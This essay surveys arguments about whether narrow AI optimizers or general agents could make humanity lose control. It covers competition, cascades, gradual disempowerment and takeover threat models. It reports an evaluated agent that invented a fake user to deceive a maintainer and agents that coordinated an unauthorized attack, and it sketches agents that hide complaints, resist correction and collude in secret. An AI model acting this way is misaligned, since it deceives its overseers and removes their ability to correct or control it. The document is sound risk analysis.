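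Clarke separates narrow from general systems only when discussing opposition, but the distinction matters for the other mechanisms too:

| Mechanism | Are narrow optimizers enough? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Collective action problems | Yes | The pressure comes from rivals who use the software, however simple it is |
| Regulatory capture | Yes | Owners and managers do the lobbying |
| Ambiguity | Mostly | Good figures can divide opinion, though more general systems could add planned deception |
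| Dependency | Only if they do much of society's work | Many small systems can be as hard to remove as one large one, but replacing whole professions probably takes broader abilities |
| Opposition | Only in a weak form | Narrow systems can learn local tricks, while organized resistance requires long-term plans |

Clarke illustrates the weak form of opposition with an AI police service that has limited resources and must minimize complaints before the end of the day. The service might offer better protection to people who don't file complaints, but it would not run an advertising campaign to convince the public that complaining is useless, because the campaign would take effect too late. A more general AI could do much worse, for example by cutting the funds for research into better objectives or undermining the leaders of a reform movement. Clarke concludes that "our prospects certainly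 seem better" in a services world.

This fits Drexler's argument that deadlines remove the motive for long schemes. It does not fully solve the problem, because small effects can add up. If the service favours people who keep quiet, every day for ten years, residents may learn not to complain as thoroughly as they would from a deliberate campaign. No system would have planned that result, but no system would defend it either, and a new police chief could end the practice by changing the score if someone had noticed it. Vanessa Kosoy, another AI alignment researcher, raised a different doubt in a comment on Clarke's post, arguing that long-term planning brings such large economic, political and military returns that people have strong incentives to build general systems anyway.

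### What the historical precedents support

Clarke looks for the five mechanisms in three historical cases. In the case of climate change, collective action problems, lobbying and ambiguity delayed a response until some of the damage was irreversible. According to Clarke, five oil companies have spent €251 million on lobbying in Europe since 2010. However, the damage is permanent because of the physics of the climate, not because of anything like dependency on AI or opposition from it.

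Clarke considers the British colonization of New Zealand a fairly close analogy to the whimper story, and Shah agreed. The Māori were the only inhabitants in 1769 and had lost much of their control over the country's future by 1872. Trade with the British made each tribe better off at first, and tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars. About 540 chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi. In 1848 the British bought over 30% of the country for about 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money, and later they broke agreements, confiscated land and went to war. But the British could make and revise plans across every area of life, so the case is better evidence about general agents than about narrow optimizers.

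The agricultural revolution is the closest match. Farming arguably made life worse on average for thousands of years, through epidemics, harder labour and a poorer diet, though researchers dispute this. Farming communities grew larger than their neighbours and displaced them. After some generations they could not return to hunting and gathering, because their populations were too large to feed that way and people had lost the skills. Wheat is not an agent and no one needed to plan the outcome, so the case suggests that competition and dependency alone can lock in a harmful practice.

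Three cases in which people got stuck don't show how often this happens. Clarke calls the evidence far from decisive and suggests looking for cases in which the mechanisms failed to produce lock-in. The severity of lock-in is also unclear. Clarke describes possibilities ranging from slow human extinction to a world much better than today's, in which people corrected the proxies along the way but still missed most of what the future could have offered. Clarke reads Christiano as expecting something in between, with human values surviving as one influence among many. People who care about humanity's long-term potential could regard that outcome as a catastrophe, even if those who care mainly about people now alive might accept it.

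### Three objections

In the late 1940s, the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, the best-known computer method for optimizing under constraints. When he tried it on his own diet, the first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. After he removed vinegar from the list of foods, the program recommended 200 bouillon cubes a day. He gave up several rounds later. In *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, the pseudonymous writer Grue_Slinky (2019) uses this episode to argue that people try a new method everywhere, quickly see where it fails, and then use it only for the problems it can solve. Computers handle only what people can express in numbers, but decades of computing have not stopped people from caring about love or justice.

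One reply in the discussion was that the whimper story applies only once AI is responsible for a very large share of the economy, perhaps over 90%, which has no historical precedent. On this view, Dantzig's vinegar example doesn't count against the story, but the story also becomes very hard to test before it is too late. A better reply is that Dantzig's program only gave advice, which he could ignore. A system that acts on its own can do harm before anyone checks its output, as the two booksellers' prices did for weeks. How much this matters depends on how quickly people notice the harm, and an error like 500 gallons of vinegar is unusually easy to notice.

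Grue_Slinky also saw no particular evidence of the whimper story by the end of 2019, even though companies already used a lot of machine learning. Defenders answered that AI still had little economic effect, and that bias in software was an early sign because nobody can fully measure fairness. Shah later questioned whether biased policing software is a good example, since people might choose a biased program even after careful thought if the alternative were biased officers and more crime. Clarke accepted the point, but added that choosing the program could entrench it and set a precedent for more capable ones. Another reply cited the computer scientist Stuart Russell's claim that social media algorithms make people's views more extreme because extreme users are easier to predict. If true, that would be a clear case of a narrow optimizer changing the people it serves to raise its score, but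 the claim needs evidence from actual feeds.

The remaining objection is that there is no clear reason why measurability should matter more than machine learning's other weaknesses. For example, deep learning also needs a lot of data, and a country's economic output provides a few hundred data points at most. Deep learning might therefore advance the study of individual markets much faster than the study of whole economies, and one could invent a disaster story about that too. The reply was a forecast that deep learning will probably overcome its other limits, and that the ability most likely to remain out of reach is doing what people mean rather than what they measure.

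A better reason to treat measurement separately is that a more capable learner can make do with less data but will only reach a bad target sooner, since the mistake is in its instructions. Training on people's judgments eases the problem, because people can often recognize a good answer without being able to define one. But their judgments are also a proxy. Neth attributes the flattery and deception of some language models to this kind of training, which rewards answers that users like.

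## The case that the danger lies in competition and tight coupling

Critch thinks people could lose control of the world even if developers solved the problem of bad proxies and every AI system did roughly what its owner wanted, because the owners would be competing. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a 2021 post, he tells several stories in which humanity dies out although no single person, company or machine is the cause. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) categorize such dangers separately from misuse and from AI systems with the wrong goals, because they can arise even if no single system behaves badly.

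### A process that anyone can carry out

Critch calls the source of the danger a "robust agent-agnostic process". It is robust because it continues when disturbed, and agent-agnostic because it does not depend on which participants perform which steps. His harmless example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker gets distracted, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. The person in front may change several times, and the group still arrives. To keep one member away, it may be easier to change the whole group's mind than that one person's. Critch suspects that dangerous processes are similar. Correcting or shutting down one AI system or company may not stop them, and may even be harder than changing the conditions under which all the systems and companies operate.

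In one of Critch's stories, two countries build AI systems to detect attacks, and each threatens all-out retaliation. In one version, the detection system launches the weapons itself. In another, officers read its output and have public orders to retaliate. A false alarm kills everyone in both versions, because the standing threat of retaliation matters more than who or what launches the weapons. Critch grants that more reliable detectors would also reduce the danger. This is his only story in which narrow software is clearly enough to cause the disaster, since the system only has to detect attacks, but people supply the weapons and the orders to use them.

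A robust process usually has a control loop that keeps it on course. Critch argues that competitive pressure can be that loop in an economy. Firms that produce faster and more cheaply grow, and the others shrink, so production keeps moving towards faster methods no matter who introduces them. If one firm refuses to automate, its customers go to a rival that has automated. An observer could therefore predict the direction of change without knowing which jobs will disappear first. Critch adds that some such processes are useful, and he supports a proposal to use competition to improve regulators' methods too.

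### The Production Web

Critch's main story begins with an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Rival companies sell it as a management assistant that studies a firm's cash flows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers soon let it direct their staff, and firms that do without it fall behind. The most automated firms, in sectors such as materials, construction and utilities, begin to trade mainly with each other, and within a few years software and robots replace nearly all their workers. Goods become so cheap that nobody can prove in court that consumers have suffered. By the time people agree that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, the factories are well defended and everyone depends on them. Farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen run out.

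In a second version, coding assistants come first, and engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and prosper, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. In the fastest version, software organizations broker deals in a new digital currency and reach almost every major company within 150 days. All the versions end the same way, but Critch wrote the endings, so they illustrate what robustness would mean and are not evidence that the real economy is robust.

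Narrow optimizers could carry out some of the steps but not others:

| Step in the story | Could narrow optimizers do it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Find more profitable prices, routes and staffing levels | Yes | Each task has a score and a short horizon |
| Make slower firms automate | Yes | Customers and investors apply the pressure, however simple the software |
| Replace managers and chief executives | Probably not | The work includes negotiating, settling conflicts and revising plans |
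| Run much of the economy without people | Only collectively | It would take services for almost every task, and a way to coordinate them |
| Outpace regulators | In part | Simple programs can act faster than people can check, but finding new ways around the rules takes planning |
| Keep factories running against people's wishes | Only if people depend on them | Active defence takes planning, while dependence does not |
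| Use up land, water and air | Yes | This is an externality, which ordinary factories can also cause |

Narrow optimizers are thus enough for the competitive pressure and the physical damage. But the middle of the story, in which companies stop needing people, requires either general agents or something close to Drexler's full set of services.

### Where a loyal firm would turn against its owners

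Christiano, who attributes the failure in his own whimper story to the targets that systems pursue, was puzzled by the Production Web. In the discussion of Critch's post, he asked when a firm that serves its shareholders would start using its resources against them. He argued that a loyal firm would also automate, join the trading network and produce as efficiently as it could. Competition explains why it would produce and reinvest a lot, but not why the proceeds would stop reaching its owners. If food and oxygen ran short, a loyal AI executive would work as hard to secure them as to build factories, and it would tell the board what was happening. Christiano concluded that the systems in the story must be misaligned in the ordinary sense, and that the most direct remedy is to align each one with its owner.

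Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees and that competition reduces it. At first the automated chief executive meets the board regularly to receive corrections. The board then decides that these meetings slow the company down and tells the executive to act without them. The executive may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to reach an agreement, and antitrust law makes agreements between rivals harder. Critch also warns against treating nearly perfect alignment as perfect. If each decision preserved 99.99% of what the owners value and the losses multiplied, about 37% would remain after 10,000 decisions and practically nothing after a million. This calculation holds only if losses compound and nobody repairs them, which is the point in dispute.

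Christiano answered that an executive who keeps the board content while drifting away from what it wants is a central example of misalignment. He also doubted that ruthless competitors gain much. Suppose the average owner reinvests 99% of income, while another reinvests 95% and spends the rest on human needs. Christiano estimated that the second owner's share of the world would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the rate of reinvestment, the share would fall by only about a third, which strengthens his point. Carl Shulman, another participant, added that a few governments hold most of the world's power and that honest AI advisers would warn their leaders of approaching extinction. Critch's personal guess was still a 10% or greater chance of a fatal race to the bottom between cultures this century, against about 3% for a takeover by a single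 power.

Christiano relies on a loyal executive to warn the board that the whole industry is heading for disaster, which a narrow optimizer such as a pricing program cannot do. But people still run the firm and can notice trouble themselves, so the harm would have to happen too fast for them or come from a combination of parts that none of them understands.

### Normal accidents

Perrow described accidents of this kind in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, which he wrote after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but a control room light led the operators to believe it had closed. They misread the state of the reactor and cut back the emergency cooling water it needed.

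Perrow's explanation combines tight coupling with complex interaction, in which parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, so its operators can usually tell what is going wrong. A university's departments interact in many odd ways, but they are loosely coupled, so a week's delay seldom does much harm. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so its operators need time to understand a surprising fault but do not have it. Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, even if they are rare.

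Dulac and colleagues hold that designers can usually choose looser coupling, but competition gives firms a reason not to. A car factory that cuts its stock of seats from a week's supply to two hours' saves on storage. It then needs a live link to the seat maker's production line, and the seat maker may need one to its foam supplier. A rival that keeps a week's stock pays to store it every day and benefits only in a crisis. Critch regards building tightly coupled systems as a robust agent-agnostic process, since engineers often deal with the problems of one tight link by adding another.

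### How a cascade grows

A simple model shows why extra links can matter so much. If each failure directly triggers R others on average, one initial failure causes R more, those cause R², and so on. The expected total is 1 + R + R² + …, which equals 1/(1 − R) when R is below 1.

| R | Expected total from one failure |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 1 | No finite limit |

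Raising R from 0.5 to 0.55 adds about a fifth of a failure to the expected total, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 adds ten. At 1, each failure causes one more on average. Most cascades would still die out quickly by chance, but a few would be so large that the expected total is infinite. Above 1, some cascades continue until nothing is left that can fail. If R is 1.1 and the number of failures that each one triggers follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, about 18% of initial failures would start such a cascade.

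R, the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes, can rise without any part becoming less reliable. If every firm supplies nine others, and each customer has a 10% chance of failing when its supplier does, R is 0.9. If every firm takes on two more customers, R becomes 1.1. Each new contract may be sensible, and business would look the same on an ordinary day. The programs that arrange the contracts can therefore push R past the threshold of 1 without planning for anything beyond their own task.

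The model leaves out a great deal. Real networks are finite, some firms have many more connections than others, and R can change during a crisis. R rises if every customer turns to the same overloaded supplier, and falls if people step in or firms have spare stock.

### A price bubble on a smart grid

Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, apply this kind of reasoning to an electricity network. In their scenario, software in each home decides when to run appliances and when to sell power from the roof. Other programs pool the homes into "virtual power plants", and trading programs buy and sell electricity. A price bubble forms in four steps:

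1. A favourable forecast for renewable energy pushes a program's measure of market sentiment above a threshold.
2. Several trading programs treat this as a signal to buy, and the price rises slightly.
3. Programs and people who follow price trends see the rise and buy too.
4. The trade press reports the rise, which improves sentiment and starts the cycle again.

Hypothetical numbers show how the cascade formula applies to this scenario. Suppose the forecast leads programs to buy 100 megawatt-hours, and every 100 bought prompts trend-followers to buy another 60. R is then 0.6, and total purchases reach 250. If press reports prompt a further 30 for every 100 bought, R rises to 0.9 and the total to 1,000. If other programs also sell when prices look too high, cancelling 40 of every 100 bought, R falls to 0.5 and the total to 200. The trend-followers use the same rule in all three cases, so a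 regulator could not predict the total by testing them alone.

These programs have to process news in real time, place orders by themselves and improve their bids from past results. Darius and colleagues cite studies documenting all three abilities, none of which requires a general agent, in financial or energy trading. They also cite research that found herding in energy markets during oil-price swings and the Covid-19 pandemic. That research covers market participants in general, so it does not establish that AI makes herding worse. They accept that mature trading programs would not follow a trend forever, but argue that even brief imitation can do damage. When the bubble bursts, prices may fall suddenly, as in the 2010 flash crash.

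The paper also describes a separate way that a blackout could happen. In this scenario, programs that cooperate to keep the grid stable learn their own signalling code, which people cannot read. Operators have a reason to allow this, because one method cut communication by up to 30–40% while keeping the voltage at least as stable. But the code may work only in familiar conditions. A fault or an attacker's false message could break the coordination, and failures could then spread between the power lines and the communication network that controls them. Italy's 2003 blackout supports this last step, because a power failure spread into the communication system, which made the blackout worse. The earlier steps rest on laboratory work and conjecture.

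### Smaller harms that weaken society

In the cascade model, the same small fault can die out or spread everywhere, depending on the state of the network. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, makes a similar argument about society as a whole. Most discussions of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, assume a decisive event such as a takeover by a superintelligence. Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" hypothesis is that many lesser disruptions gradually reduce society's resilience until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. Greenhouse gases do harm in a similar way, as many minor emissions add up to a serious total.

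The paper illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Faked media have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and surveillance has eroded trust. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control more than 70% of global wealth. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. Governments busy with crises at home cannot organize a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

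This scenario involves no superintelligence, but its AI systems go well beyond narrow optimizers. Assistants adapt their persuasion to each person, AI systems handle their own maintenance and creative development, and small laboratories use AI to design pathogens. The trigger is an orchestrated attack, so hostile planning also plays a part. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that today's world is far more connected, as Covid-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble spreads quickly around the world, but most of the disruption to trade and daily life passed, so it is poor evidence that the damage would be permanent.

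*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) divides a related argument into three claims: AI will cause several kinds of harm, the harms together will be much worse than the sum of each alone, and the result will be an existential catastrophe. The argument depends mostly on the second claim. If cyberattacks alone would do 10 units of harm and disinformation alone another 10, the two together must do much more than 20.

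Bales's main reason is that some harms reduce society's ability to deal with the rest. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest that weakens the state. Repeated emergencies use up money and staff, as Covid-19 did in Britain's health service. Wealthy people who can pay for private hospitals and gated communities have less reason to fix what is failing outside them, and disinformation makes it harder to agree on what is wrong. Bales acknowledges that interactions can also help, for instance if a dramatic accident leads to regulation that prevents other harms, but sets such cases aside because the paper is about how things could go badly. The argument therefore supports the possibility of a polycrisis without estimating how likely one is.

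Bales initially assumes that power remains spread among many human institutions, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI agent has unlimited ambitions. In this scenario, AI still equals or beats people at many tasks, and an AI chief executive might pursue a range of strategies for its shareholders. Bales drops these assumptions for the final claim, in which the routes to existential catastrophe are extreme concentration of power, loss of control to interacting AI systems, and takeover by AI that seeks power. Bales explains that the assumptions describe how the period begins and need not hold at its end. That is reasonable, but it means AI of modest ambition produces the crisis, while dictators or much more powerful AI make it permanent.

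### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains how people could permanently lose influence without a crash or a takeover. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people. In the United States, labour receives about 60% of economic output, and consumer spending equals about 70% of output. People can buy coffee because they earn money by doing useful work, and their money gives farmers, shippers and baristas a reason to supply it. People can deliberately exert control through voting, strikes and boycotts, but the need for workers also protects them without anyone organizing it.

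If AI does most of the work, that protection weakens. Wages shrink, and firms gain less by pleasing ordinary consumers. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies can use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to use the state to protect their incomes. Competition drives the change, as in Critch's story. Expectations can speed it up, because firms and students who expect machines to take over a skill invest less in learning it, which makes the machines more necessary.

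In the milder of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people grow richer but make fewer and fewer of the decisions that shape the economy. In the harsher one, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities in an economy that looks wealthy.

All this requires AI far more capable than milk-ordering programs. The paper contrasts earlier machines, which automated narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic and left people to move into more complex work, with AI, which it predicts will rival people in nearly all cognitive work. But the argument requires only that machines can jointly replace people, not that any one machine can do everything. Drexler's services would meet that condition if they covered most jobs, even if each stayed within its bounds.

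The accounts therefore differ in how much they imply about narrow systems:

| Account | AI it assumes | What narrow optimizers could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Darius and colleagues | Trading and control programs that learn | The whole price bubble, and possibly a blackout |
| Kasirzadeh | Many assistants, agents and specialized tools, but no superintelligence | Unstable markets, surveillance and some job losses |
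| Bales | AI that matches people at many tasks, but no insatiable agents | Several of the early harms and some of their interactions |
| Critch | Planning software that can run companies | Competitive pressure and environmental damage |
| Kulveit and colleagues | AI that rivals people in nearly all cognitive work | Little, unless many services together cover most jobs |

### The missing steps

Critics complain that these accounts describe a bad outcome without clearly explaining what would lead to it or what would decide whether it happens. AI that is better than people at forecasting and coordination might equally make the world easier to manage. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that a few dozen people control the leading states and AI companies, and that if their AI systems are aligned, truthful assistants could tell them they are heading for catastrophe. The post finds little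 argument in the paper for why these people would keep competing until they too lost power.

*Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* argues that by the time superintelligent advisers exist, weaker AI systems will have spread through the institutions that build those advisers, making people less relevant and changing the incentives. Limited systems could therefore weaken human control before more capable ones arrive. Researchers can check this prediction in existing firms and public offices.

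Some newer work lays out the steps more plainly. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) draws the economic version as a flowchart, in which more capable AI spreads, displaces people from their jobs and leaves them unable to afford basic needs. The last step happens only if governments and owners fail to share the proceeds, so the paper focuses much of its prevention on that step. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* describes a 2026 paper by Subramanyam Sahoo with a different chain, in which people delegate more to AI because they are slower than it, their own abilities wither, and resistance becomes harder. *Preconditions* also questions whether today's institutions are as well aligned with people as Kulveit and colleagues suppose. If they are not, the feedback that should correct mistakes may already be weak.

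Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the more basic criticism that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include only feedback that makes matters worse, so that society slides into catastrophe without meaningful opposition. History suggests that people would organize, fight over the technology and take different paths in different countries. Even the expectation of powerful AI could cause upheaval before the AI arrives, much as a sound bank can fail because its customers believe it will. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity".

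The criticism is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, whose diagram includes temporary recoveries and who mentions feedback that can contain a crisis. Kulveit and colleagues also ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and argue that pressure from one institution would undermine resistance in another. But none of these papers estimates how strong the resistance would be. In the cascade model, resistance lowers R while competition and tighter links raise it, so predicting whether R ends up above or below 1 requires estimating both. Kasirzadeh says researchers still have to build models of these shifting feedbacks and test them against history. For now, the four-step price bubble comes closest to answering the criticism, because a regulator with trading records could look for each step and measure how much further buying each purchase triggers.

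## The case that severe danger still requires general agents

In most of these stories, the steps where people permanently lose control require software that can plan. In 2021 the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo made a similar point about Christiano's whimper story, in a post on the risks of AI that is neither general nor an agent. Christiano replied that he had not meant narrow AI. His reply matters because people often use the story to argue that AI could be catastrophic without agents.

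### Ngo's objections to a narrow whimper story

Ngo started from two expectations, that new technologies usually do more good than harm and that people tend to stop harmful uses. As an example of the first, even a search engine that optimizes easily measured numbers gives people far better access to information than they had before. Ngo admitted that the second is less reliable, since plenty of harmful uses continue, but he thought an unprecedented harm should bring unprecedented support for preventing it. He did not think half a blog post and Clarke's follow-up were enough evidence to overturn both expectations.

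Ngo's main objection was that the worst behaviour in the story is too difficult for narrow systems. A program can learn which advertisements attract clicks because it gets feedback within seconds, millions of times a day, but it can't learn in the same way which kinds of extortion will lead to an arrest, because the feedback comes months later and there are few cases. Likewise, a police system that hides crime would have to keep independent surveys from revealing the truth. Ngo argued that a system pushing a simple number to an extreme while inventive people resist must account for many things that are hard to measure, which takes reasoning roughly as general as a person's.

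A system that can reason so generally should also be able to follow a vague instruction, as a new employee can after seeing a few examples, so its developers shouldn't need to give it a crude target. If it instead learned the wrong goal in training and now deceives anyone who tries to correct it, then it is the misaligned general agent that AI safety researchers have long worried about, and the whimper story doesn't describe a separate danger.

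Ngo also doubted that competition would force people to hand over so much power. The biggest technology companies have cash reserves of up to several hundred billion dollars, so they can afford to turn down a risky gain. Governments already regulate banks and hospitals to prevent much smaller harms. He thought voters barely scrutinized laws, so politicians were not under pressure to optimize every one. Military rivalry might create stronger pressure, but he expected it to depend on a few decisive technologies rather than on reorganizing the whole of society.

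Finally, he saw no reason why millions of optimizers with different goals would all push in one direction, and he expected them mostly to cancel out. This argument is less convincing than his point about extortion, because systems with opposing goals can still deplete something that none of them measures. For example, a video app and a shopping app that compete for a person's evening both take time from sleep.

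### Christiano's correction

Christiano answered that he had said nothing about narrowness or agency, and that his argument hardly depended on either. When Ngo asked whether the systems in the whimper story have a detailed understanding of the world and adapt their behaviour to reach their goals, he said yes. Some of the confusion came from the phrase "trial and error", which Ngo took to describe how the systems work. Christiano meant that developers try many systems and keep the ones that get good results without understanding how they get them, although the systems themselves understand what they are doing.

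Christiano even accepted a version of Ngo's conclusion. He said that his story is about agents if anything that can steer the future counts as one, and he agreed that "non-agentic" reasoning is not a concern. They discussed Facebook's news feed as an example. Ngo thought the feed steered the world weakly towards political polarization without being an agent. Christiano compared it to a toaster, which steers the world towards more toast. A better toaster has no wider power over events, and he expected the same of a better feed, because any polarization it causes is a side effect of short-term choices. Experiments on users would come closer to real steering if a company ran them on far more people and for much longer.

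They also disagreed about competition. Christiano expected AI to make measurable goals easier to reach than other goals, so that organizations with measurable goals would end up with more of the world's resources. He was not predicting that competition would get fiercer. Ngo replied that this holds only if success depends on people who watch the numbers. A firm that maximizes this year's revenue growth, for example, is more likely to go bankrupt than one that seeks sustainable growth. Christiano answered that long-term survival and profit are measurable goals too.

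Christiano replied to Ngo's dilemma that a general system can follow a vague instruction and still learn the wrong thing from it. Suppose developers train an adviser on how people rate its advice after a week, then check it against ratings after a year, but really care about how the advice would look after a hundred years. Ngo thought that a system which passed the one-year check without training on it would probably have learned to be helpful, since there are few other ways to do well on both. Christiano thought the week and the year were too similar. Both ratings measure whether people are pleased, so a system that aims to please could do well on both, and developers would have no test to distinguish it from one that aims to help. He was far from certain of this. He would tell pessimists that the chance of getting the helpful kind was at least 25% or 50% if people really tried, and tell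 optimists that it was at most 50% or 75%.

By the end, Ngo was much more sympathetic to the argument as he now understood it. He added a note to his post saying that his reading was apparently not the intended one and that he no longer fully endorsed the section, and he removed the section from the copy on another forum. A commenter made the same correction under Ben Pace's 2020 summary of Christiano's post, writing that the systems in the first part are "NOT" narrow or non-agentic. The summary shows how easily the misreading arises. Pace called the whimper story "failure by loss of control" and the sudden collapse "failure by enemy action", and used the word "agents" mainly for the collapse.

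The whimper story therefore doesn't show that its author thinks narrow AI could make people lose control of the future. Anyone making that claim has to argue for it separately and answer Ngo's objections. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result about omitted attributes and Clarke's collective action problems still apply, because neither requires an agent. But the sophisticated deception and the organized resistance to reform do require one, and they are most of what makes the outcome permanent.

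### Whether a halfway world could last

Carl Shulman, commenting on *What failure looks like* in 2019, argued that a world in which AI systems slowly mislead people would not last long, because it would end up near one of two extremes. If people had AI that was fairly well aligned, they would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and undo most of the harm, such as manipulation by programs that maximize clicks on Facebook. If they had already lost the power to undo it, they would lose nearly all control over the future. Shulman allowed for one kind of mixed outcome, in which AI systems take over some countries, such as the United States and China, while those in others, such as Japan, stay under human control.

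Christiano had conceded part of this earlier in the discussion. He expected catastrophic AI to arrive only shortly before an explosion in technology and growth, so the period he had described "could be pretty brief" to an onlooker. He wrote that if there is a Dyson sphere (a structure that captures a star's energy) in 2050, it isn't clear that anyone will care what happened in 2048 and 2049. He focused on that brief period because it holds the last chances to prevent the disaster. He later agreed with Shulman that a robot takeover would follow, perhaps about a year later.

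Another commenter, SoerenMind, doubted that fairly well-aligned AI would fix itself so easily. When asked to solve alignment, such a system may again pursue the wrong goal, such as producing a solution that only looks right. The plan works if people can check the answers, but in that case supervising AI would not have been very hard anyway. Rohin Shah was more hopeful and expected people to use AI to improve their own reasoning as the systems became more capable.

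Shulman's argument depends on AI that can do alignment research or seize power. A milk-ordering program can do neither, so the argument gives no reason to expect either extreme in a world with only narrow optimizers. Harm from bad proxies could then continue for decades, as harm from bad laws often does, while people remained able to fix it. The argument gives a reason to expect that general AI would soon overshadow such harm, but it provides no estimate of how much harm could occur before then.

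Vanessa Kosoy's argument about the returns to long-term planning suggests that people would not rely only on narrow systems for long. In her comment on Clarke's post, she described the move from bounded services to general agents as a tragedy of the commons, in which each actor gains from something that ruins everyone if they all do it. Suppose a shipping company uses a program that sets its freight rates. A system that could also negotiate with ports, prepare for a canal closure and order the ships the company will need in three years might earn it far more. The company has a reason to buy that system even if it would prefer that nobody had one. Kosoy expected such systems to benefit their owners in the short term and eventually destroy everything that people value.

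Christiano made the related point to Ngo that making as much money as possible in the next 100 minutes is an almost useless task, except in fields such as day trading, where the market price immediately shows how well a trader is doing. Most valuable work involves preparing for the future and gaining the freedom to act in it. This helps explain why narrow optimizers are common in trading, pricing and advertising, and why businesses would want something else for most other work.

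Drexler would answer that the shipping company's directors can keep making the long-term decisions and buy bounded services for forecasts and ship designs. That would capture some of the returns Kosoy describes, but only as long as the directors' judgment doesn't limit the company. Companies already sell general agents and many people use them, so Kosoy's prediction about incentives has done better than the hope that people would be content with bounded services. Her prediction about where those incentives lead has not been tested.

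### What agency adds

A general agent can do three things that narrow optimizers cannot: plan across many areas of life, resist correction, and coordinate with others on purpose. The courier firm that scores its drivers on minutes per delivery shows the difference. Suppose the firm replaces its routing program with a general agent that tries to improve the same score by any means it can find:

| Ability | Routing program | General agent |
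|---|---|---|
| Planning across areas | Learns that double-parking saves time | Could also lobby the council to change the parking rules, or rewrite contracts so that a late parcel counts as on time |
| Resisting correction | Works on whatever score the firm gives it tomorrow | Could hide complaints from bus passengers, or persuade the manager to leave the score alone |
| Coordinating on purpose | Sends vans to the same street as rival programs, with no contact between them | Could agree with rival firms' agents to divide up the streets and keep the agreement secret |

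The routing program blocks a street, but a general agent could make the closure last and make it hard for people to discover and even harder to end. The agent's abilities also strengthen one another, since an agent that expects the manager to change the score next month can prepare now and get help.

Christiano has most recently stressed the ability to resist human control. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports his argument that an AI system opposed to human control could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government then tried to shut it down, ordinary people might not be able to tell whether the AI, the government or technology companies had caused the trouble. In the whimper story, people also disagree in good faith about whether anything is wrong, but their confusion is a by-product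 of figures that look good. An agent could cause such confusion deliberately, when it would do the most damage.

AI systems have already behaved in related ways on a small scale. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that in a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a Claude agent posted malicious code and then invented a user of the software to persuade the human maintainer that the code was reasonable. Inventing a user would not have helped a program that only learns which settings raise a score.

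AI agents have also recently coordinated on purpose. OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work independently on a very difficult cybersecurity test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that some of the agents used an unauthorized message board and coordinated a multi-day attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two of the three investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI systems. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents used the board and describes a hierarchy in which one agent assigned jobs to others.

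A price ceiling in either bookseller's program would have stopped the price climb on Amazon. The OpenAI agents shared their work and divided up tasks, so removing one would not necessarily have stopped the rest. The episode is good evidence that current agents can organize themselves even when their developers intend to keep them apart. Because it comes from a test of hacking ability, it is much weaker evidence of how often agents would do so while booking travel or ordering stock.

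Christiano now gives most of his attention to agents. In a November 2026 lecture, he said there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (reported in *Driverless*, Wells 2026). By a takeover, he meant that AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots", and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the American military. He put the chance of a takeover at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. Days later, in an interview published as *Paul Christiano* (Patel 2026), he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than 1%. He also put the chance that superintelligence will exist within that year at about one in three if nobody slows down.

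These figures are one expert's judgment, not the output of a model. Christiano also still takes the problem of measurement seriously. Field reports that he and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton warn that training rewards AI for getting a high score and does not teach it to help people. That score is a proxy, which now explains how a powerful agent could end up with the wrong goals. On this account, the severe danger comes from what the agent can do to pursue them.

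### How much harm remains without agents

The best reply to these arguments is that they show how agents make matters worse, not that the harm without agents must be small. Showing that narrow systems are fairly safe would require finding a limit on the damage they can do together, and neither Ngo nor Shulman offers one.

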